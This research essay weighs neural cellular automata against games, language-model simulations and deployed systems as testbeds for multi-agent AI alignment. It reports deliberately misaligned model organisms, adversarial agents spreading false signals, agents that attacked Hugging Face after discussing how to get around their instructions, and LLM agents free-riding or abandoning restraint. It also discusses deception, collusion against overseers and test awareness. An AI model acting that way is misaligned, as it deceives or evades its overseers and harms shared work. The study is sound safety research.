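*No Learning from Minimal Models* (Fumagalli, 2015) argues that we can't learn anything about a real target from a very simple model unless we add information or assumptions about that target. But if we need to know a lot about the target first, the model may be unnecessary. Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. His book *Across the Boundaries*, reviewed in Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, proposes to avoid it by breaking the process into stages and comparing the model with the target at the stages where they are most likely to differ.

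Steel's main example concerns aflatoxins, poisons that caused liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Nobody could ethically feed them to people to find out which animal humans resemble, so researchers compared how the three species process the poisons. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice made the poisons harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Researchers could therefore establish that the rat was the better model without observing the whole path from poison to cancer in humans.

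We can divide the attack on the digit automaton into stages in the same way. A foreign cell sends a misleading signal, a neighboring original cell changes its state, that cell passes the change on, and eventually the whole group gives the wrong answer. Agents are most likely to differ from cells in the middle two stages, because an agent can ask for evidence or ignore a sender.

Experiments with agents provide some information about these stages. El and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini agents working on maths problems almost ignored messages from neighbours labelled unfriendly, so a hostile agent might first have to appear friendly. De Marzo and colleagues' stubborn agents changed other agents' opinions, but every agent in those groups could see all the others' opinions, so none had to pass anything on.

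Most digits recovered once the foreign cells were gone, but the group of Gemma agents that had switched sides on the gender question did not switch back after the stubborn agents left. One likely reason is that each cell in the digit still has its own pixel and can use it to work out the answer again, while the Gemma agents had only one another's opinions to go on. So although a minority changed the majority's answer in both systems, removing the attackers is a good remedy only in the automaton.

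Researchers could make a more direct comparison by giving the digit task to language-model agents. Each agent would know the brightness of one small patch of the image and could write only to its neighbours. Researchers could then replace one agent with a hostile one and measure how often the others repeat a false claim without checking it. If agents repeat such claims about as readily as cells do, that would be a reason to think other results about cells also apply to agents.

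Steel's circle is still a problem here. Toxicologists use rats because they can't experiment on people, but researchers can often experiment on groups of agents directly, as De Marzo and colleagues did with 50 agents. A substitute would be most useful for groups that are too large or dangerous to run, or that don't exist yet, but these are the groups whose inner workings we know least about.

### Models that researchers misalign on purpose

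AI safety researchers also study a testbed much closer to its target. A "model organism" is a language model deliberately trained to misbehave. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses several of them because small training sets can produce clear, controlled failures. One is trained only on examples in which a user gives a correct answer and the model confirms it. If the trained model then also confirms wrong answers, it has learned to agree with users instead of checking what they say.

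Researchers disagree about how much models deliberately trained to have a bad habit reveal about ordinary ones. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that this training often damages the model in other ways, which can distort tests of the tools meant to detect the habit. They examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, for example about whether to buy a car. These models scored 85.7% as high as the original model on a test of chat quality. On a measure of how closely their written reasoning resembled the original's, they scored 46.7%.

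Wang and colleagues then installed the same rules with a gentler training method, and both scores improved. They also applied a tool that translates a model's intermediate states into words. The tool tended to get better at revealing the hidden rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered the most. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the results of testing a detection tool can depend on how the model was trained.

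Organisms that behave alike can also differ internally. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) studies models that become broadly harmful after training on narrow examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice. Earlier work had found that this behaviour corresponds to much the same direction in the internal states of different models, so that removing the direction reduces the behaviour. But when the 2026 paper took the direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned, even though the two shared a base model.

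An NCA differs from the agents it would stand for much more than these organisms do. Wang and colleagues can compare each organism with the model it came from by giving both the same tests of knowledge, conversation and reasoning, but a cell with 16 numbers can't take any of these tests.

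## Which alignment questions can the automata answer, and which need another testbed?

Researchers can't give cells the tests they give language models, but some questions about collective alignment still apply to cells. For example, researchers can ask whether a group recovers after losing members without assuming that the members talk, plan or want anything. Studying whether a member would lie to its overseer requires another testbed, because a cell has no overseer and nothing to gain from lying.

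### Questions that suit the grid as it is

Researchers built the growing NCA to find out whether purely local rules can meet a specification for the whole system. If a trained rule produces the target picture, it proves that local rules can meet that specification. A failure is weaker evidence, because training may have missed a rule that works. Researchers can also remove hidden channels one by one to find out how much information each cell needs to store.

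Researchers can use neural cellular automata to study how repair and consensus depend on damage, noise and group size, because they can set all three exactly and run many trials. *Communication Heterogeneity and Collective Consensus in Neural Cellular Automata* averaged 4,800 runs for every point on its curves, and training one rule took only about 600 iterations. This makes it practical to measure how errors increase as damage goes from 1% to 50% of the cells, and whether accuracy drops suddenly at a level of damage that depends on the size of the grid.

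A third question is whether fully knowing the local rule is enough to predict what the collective will do. Anyone with the weights, the starting grid and the random choices can run the automaton and watch. Predicting the result without running it is harder, and for some automata, such as the Game of Life on an unlimited grid, no general method exists.

For trained rules, there has been some progress. Hartl and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on growth and form, froze a trained NCA and added a very simple change to its weights:

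W_new = W + k · a bᵀ

Here a and b are lists of numbers, and k sets the strength of the change. The original growing NCA's first layer has 48 × 128 = 6,144 weights, and such a change to it would take only 48 + 128 = 176 numbers. Hartl and colleagues trained one change to stretch an emoji sideways and another to stretch it upwards. The same changes stretched other emojis without further training, as long as the rules for those emojis came from the same base network. They also worked for sizes outside the training range.

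A researcher can sometimes predict what a change to the rule will do to a pattern they haven't tried it on. But Hartl and colleagues found these changes by training and by comparing about 25,000 trained variants, rather than by reading the weights. A safety team that wants to predict a collective's behaviour from its members' internals could practise on neural cellular automata first, where it would have a record of every weight and state. If it failed with 8,000 parameters, it would have little reason to expect success with billions, although agents that write in plain language give readers some help that cells don't.

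### Steering a salamander

Researchers can also use the automata to study how an outside signal redirects a collective. In *Goal-Guided Neural Cellular Automata*, Sudhakaran, Najarro and Risi (2022) trained an NCA with 10,167 parameters to grow a salamander and follow a person's commands to move up, down, left or right, or to stay in place. Training finds a list of 32 numbers for each of the five commands, which adds 160 parameters. At every step, the program adds the current command's list to the hidden channels of every living cell.

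During training, the salamander in the target image moved one pixel every eight steps on a grid of 64 × 64 cells. Afterwards, a person steered the salamander around a 192 × 192 grid for thousands of steps, along routes it had never taken in training, and it kept its shape.

Sudhakaran and colleagues then gave each cell only a 75% chance of updating at each step. The salamander still moved and roughly kept its shape. At 25% to 50%, it moved slightly in the right direction but partly lost its shape. Sudhakaran and colleagues conclude that they can guide the system even if only some cells receive the goal. The test doesn't fully support that claim, because the cells that miss an update change from step to step. At 75%, the chance that a particular cell misses five updates in a row is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, so almost every cell receives the command within a few steps. To represent a company in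 which some agents never get the new instructions, the same cells would have to stay uninformed throughout, and nobody has tried that here.

Stovold trained an NCA in which a one-step signal to a single cell makes a fully grown organism change colour. In an early version, the organism changed colour and then changed back. It looked the same as before but no longer responded to signals, so anyone judging by its appearance would have thought they could still control it. Stovold fixed this by keeping count of the signals during training, so that the organism had to learn to switch back and forth. With AI agents, it is also worth checking whether an operator who has redirected a group once can do so again.

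These experiments show whether a signal can spread and take effect, but not whether agents would comply with it, because a cell has no reason to resist. By contrast, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had received clear instructions and discussed how to get around them.

### Questions that need a different grid

Researchers would have to change the Petri Dish NCA to study whether rival learners can coexist in a way that suits their owners, because its species have no owners. They could add two, one who wants a lizard and one who wants a gecko, then vary how far the two pictures overlap and measure how much of each survives. The owners have no conflict if the pictures don't overlap, but one has to lose if they overlap completely. Tests with partial overlap would show whether the species find the available compromises.

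Another question is how a group copes with newcomers that follow other rules. The attack on the digit automaton was a one-sided test of this, because only the foreign cells had been trained for it. A fairer experiment would train the original cells alongside several foreign rules, some helpful and some hostile, and then test them with rules not used in training. The cells would still have no mechanism for checking a newcomer's affiliation or keeping it out.

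### What the cells lack

Other questions concern things that have no counterpart in a cell, so more training or a second species would not be enough to answer them.

- An arrangement is incentive compatible if each member does best by behaving as the arrangement requires, for example by reporting honestly. To test this, a researcher needs members that have payoffs of their own and can choose to cheat. A cell has neither.
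- Bargaining requires parties that can make offers and turn them down. A cell can't hold out for a better deal or leave its neighbours.
- Deception requires a sender that gains from a false belief and a receiver that has beliefs. The foreign cells in the digit did mislead their neighbours, but an outside procedure had shaped their signals, and the neighbours could not become suspicious. The grid can show how far a misleading signal travels. It can't show when an agent would choose to send one.
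- Collusion against an overseer requires members that know someone is watching and would gain by hiding something. A researcher could train cells to hide a signal from a second network that looks for it. This would measure how well hiding can work, but the researcher would have put the wish to hide into the loss.
- Awareness of being tested requires a member that can tell a test from ordinary use and act on the difference. An NCA may behave differently once it runs for longer than it did in training, but that is because its states have drifted somewhere new, and not because it has noticed that nobody is scoring it any more.

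Finally, experiments with the automata can't settle whose values the global loss should express, because the loss comes from outside the grid and someone has to choose it before the experiment starts.

### The loss has to be right already

An NCA's training begins with a correct specification, such as the picture of the lizard, but in alignment research, finding a correct specification is part of the problem.

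The sepsis task that Srinivasan and colleagues gave their programming teams shows how much this leaves out, because its safety goal and budget are incompatible. Treating a patient costs $3,500 more than discharging one, so a budget of $1,000 per patient pays for at most 14 treatments among the 100 test patients. Since 28 of them have sepsis, even a perfect system that keeps to the budget leaves half of those 28 untreated.

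To train on this task as one trains an NCA, a designer would need a single number, such as

L = c · (missed cases) + total cost in dollars

Treating one more septic patient lowers the first term by c and raises the second by $3,500, so a perfect system treats all 28 patients if c is above $3,500 and none if it is below. End-to-end training would work equally well either way, with the loss falling smoothly, so a hospital that set c at $3,000 would have a well-trained system that treated no septic patients.

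Most people would notice that mistake, but they would find it harder to choose between two values of c when the budget also pays for other patients' care, or when a hospital, an insurer and the patients each propose a different value. Research on automata takes this choice as given.

### Games with something to gain

Researchers who study conflicting interests often use games for multi-agent reinforcement learning. Melting Pot was an early standard collection of these games. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes about 85 scenarios, which seem to call for an understanding of trust, forgiveness, reciprocity and deception. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that developers train a population of players and then place them among strangers in a game they already know. This tests how players cope with unfamiliar partners, which a standard NCA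 never has to do.

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Melting Pot needed more than 1,000 processors, and rebuilds nine of these games so that thousands of copies run at once on a graphics chip. A billion steps of a simple game now take less than three hours, compared with about 150 or 1,300 hours on Melting Pot 2.0, depending on which of two training methods is used.

Their collection also has a setting for how much players care about each other. Player i trains on a reward proportional to

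r_i + ρ · (sum of the other players' rewards)

At ρ = 0 each player is selfish, and at ρ = 1 they all share one reward. In the four-player game with the common pot, a player's slope would be proportional to −0.6 + 1.2ρ. This is the formula from Hamilton's rule with ρ in place of relatedness. A researcher can therefore raise ρ gradually, moving from a general-sum game to the common payoff of an NCA, and see at what value cooperation begins.

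Guo and colleagues did this in all nine games. In Clean Up, players earn rewards by picking apples, which grow only if someone cleans a river. In the open version of Commons Harvest, apples grow back faster when players leave nearby apples unpicked, and a patch that loses its last apple stays empty.

| ρ | Average return in Clean Up | Average return in Commons Harvest (open) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67 |
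| 0.25 | 1,260 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 | 283 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 | 393 |
| 1 | 970 | 420 |

Selfish players did badly in both Commons Harvest and Clean Up, but a fully shared reward was best only in Commons Harvest. In Clean Up, players earned nearly twice as much when they gave others' rewards half the weight of their own as they did with a fully shared reward. The likely reason is that a player who receives everyone's reward has trouble telling how much its own actions contributed. Backpropagation handles this credit assignment for the cells of an NCA. A player who receives everyone's reward can also do well without working. Agents trained by trial and error on one shared reward, modeled on the automaton's single loss, might therefore cooperate less than agents trained on a mixture of shared and individual rewards.

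### Language models by the river

The players in those games are small networks that can't explain or negotiate. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, play versions of the same two games in teams of five agents. Each agent saw only its own score, couldn't send messages, and kept notes between trials. It also had to discover hidden rules, such as which pair of tools removes which kind of waste.

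For nearly every model, fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials went on. Guo and colleagues measured this with an effective number of cleaners,

1 / Σ_i s_i²

where s_i is agent i's share of the cleaning. The result is 5 if all five do equal amounts and 1 if a single agent does everything. Some of the decline was a sensible division of labour, since the Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B teams kept both cleaning and returns high. Other teams cleaned less in total and earned less. One agent wrote in its notes that it could rely on the others' cleaning and concentrate on the harvest.

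In the orchard game, every team ate the last apple before the trial ended. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 made the apples last longest, but from the third trial on, almost all their agents concluded that restraint wasn't worthwhile.

When five different models played together, the Claude agent kept cleaning the river while two others almost stopped. The Claude agent earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In the orchard, it stopped holding back and ate as fast as the others. An NCA could not have produced either result, because both depend on an agent noticing what others do and deciding whether to tolerate it.

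This realism requires many calls to a language model, up to 5 × 5 × 400 = 10,000 for an episode of five trials with 400 steps each. Guo and colleagues ran only three episodes per model in each game, although the river game has nearly 58 million possible sets of hidden rules and the orchard game about 60 million. The main pattern is more credible because it appears across several models, but three episodes are too few to rank the models precisely.

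More runs can still mislead if they all share the same arbitrary choices. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) warns that small differences in the model, prompt or interaction protocol may grow through repeated interactions into large differences for the whole group. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) adds that the field has no rigorous standard for evaluating such simulations. Both papers are about language models that stand in for human society. When researchers are studying a group of AI agents instead, the simulated members are at least the right kind of agent, but the warning about arbitrary choices still applies.

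In these simulations, researchers can read the agents' notes, which an NCA doesn't have. But they can't inspect the weights of a closed model, and an agent's stated reason may not be what caused its action.

### Watching systems in use

Deployed systems are the most realistic testbed because they are the systems to be aligned, but they are also the hardest to learn from. Pierucci and colleagues point out that behaviour in use has many causes at once, including the platform's design, the mixture of models, human intervention and timing, so observation alone can't separate them. The investigators of the July attack had records of about 1,200 agents, but they could not find out what would have happened without the message board.

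Some testbeds fall between automata and systems in use. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a live laboratory where, over several weeks, researchers attacked autonomous agents and recorded unauthorised compliance and destructive actions. In their own experiments, a single file sets each agent's model, role, tools and connections, so they can change one of these at a time. Pierucci and colleagues recommend a similar approach: choose a risk, state which local conditions should produce it, try to produce it in an experiment, test remedies there, and compare the results with data from systems in use.

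The table compares the testbeds on the questions from this section.

| Question | NCA | Reinforcement-learning games | Language-model simulations | Deployed systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do repair and consensus depend on damage, noise and size? | yes, with thousands of runs | yes, though training takes longer | yes, with few runs | only when something fails |
| Does full knowledge of the members predict the group? | yes, as a small test case | yes, with more complex networks | only with open models | rarely, since outsiders lack access |
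| Can an outside signal redirect the group? | yes, if members never resist | yes | yes, including refusal | yes, but a failed attempt may do harm |
| Can rivals coexist, and can a group accept newcomers? | after changes | yes | yes | yes, but without a comparison group |
| Do incentives hold up, and can members bargain? | no | yes, in simple forms | yes | yes |
| Do members deceive or collude? | no | simple forms only | yes | yes, if investigators get the records |
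| Do members behave differently when tested? | no | no | partly, by varying how much it looks like a test | yes, by comparison with tests |
| Whose values should the group serve? | no | no | no | no |

No testbed can answer the last question, because it isn't about how a group behaves. The people affected have to choose, though experiments can show them the consequences of each choice, as the hospital calculation does.

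Games and language-model simulations are better starting points for most of the other alignment questions. Even Softmax, which takes cells as its model of alignment, runs its leagues with coding agents. The automata are worth using when a question needs thousands of runs and complete records, as long as someone checks whether the answer also holds for agents.

### A test of transfer

Such a check could start with Singh's most hopeful claim, that training a group under mixed protocols makes it robust to protocols it wasn't trained on. This claim is a good candidate because it has a clear measure and involves no conflict of interest.

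The researcher trains two groups at each step, one with a single protocol and one with many. Then they give a minority of each group a protocol that was absent from training and record how many percentage points of accuracy the group loses. The protection from mixed training is

R = 1 − (loss of the mixed-trained group) / (loss of the single-protocol group)

If the single-protocol group drops from 90% to 70% and the mixed-trained group from 88% to 84%, then R = 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. Before the first run, the researcher publishes a prediction, for example that R will be at least 0.5 at every step. The threshold is a matter of judgment, but it must not change later.

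Each step keeps the changes from the steps before it and adds one.

| Step | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Singh's ring of cells, tested with new ways of shuffling the channels |
| 2 | each cell has its own network instead of a shared one |
| 3 | cells learn by trial and error from a shared reward, without gradients through the whole ring |
| 4 | any cell can send signals to any other |
| 5 | a language model replaces each small network but still sends only coded symbols |
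| 6 | the agents can write plain sentences and ask each other questions |
| 7 | the team writes a program instead of voting, and suppliers' file formats and units replace the shuffled channels |

The first step is to test the automaton on shuffles it was not trained on, because the original experiment used the same shuffle for training and testing. Seven hidden channels allow 7! = 5,040 arrangements, so many can be reserved for testing. If R is below 0.5 in this test, the claim is false for the automaton, and there is no result to transfer to collectives of AI agents.

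If R first falls below 0.5 at a later step, by more than the margin of error, the prediction is refuted, and the change made at that step probably caused the drop. A failure at step 3, for example, would suggest that the protection depends on exact gradients, which a team of software agents usually lacks. The researcher should then undo the earlier changes one at a time to check whether a combination of changes caused the failure.

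A different kind of failure may occur at step 6. Singh notes that the cells' translation is fixed, so no cell can reduce its own mismatch. Agents, however, can ask what a strange message means. If the single-protocol group then loses almost nothing, these agents don't have the problem that the automaton accurately modeled, and R has no meaning because there is no harm left for mixed training to prevent.

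Step 5 needs special care because a language model has already been trained on many languages and codes before the experiment begins, so the "single-protocol" group would not really be limited to one protocol. Using invented codes would reduce this problem, as would checking before the experiment's training that the model can't already read them.

The test also needs enough runs to detect the effect. R depends on four averages, because each of the two groups is measured with and without the new protocol. If about half of all runs succeed, the standard error of the difference between the two losses is √(4 × 0.25 / n), where n is the number of runs behind each average. With 30 runs, about as many as Srinivasan and colleagues had for each set-up, the standard error is 18 percentage points. Singh calls the gap between the two kinds of training modest, so 30 runs per average would probably miss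 it. Reducing the error to 5 points takes 400 runs per average, or 1,600 in all. That many runs would be easy in the grid but expensive with a team of nine programming agents, where the researcher might have to predict only larger effects.

An eighth step could give the agents different principals. A group that passed the first seven steps might fail this one for reasons that have little to do with protocols. A supplier can sell more agents if they only work well with each other, so it has little interest in making them easy to understand.
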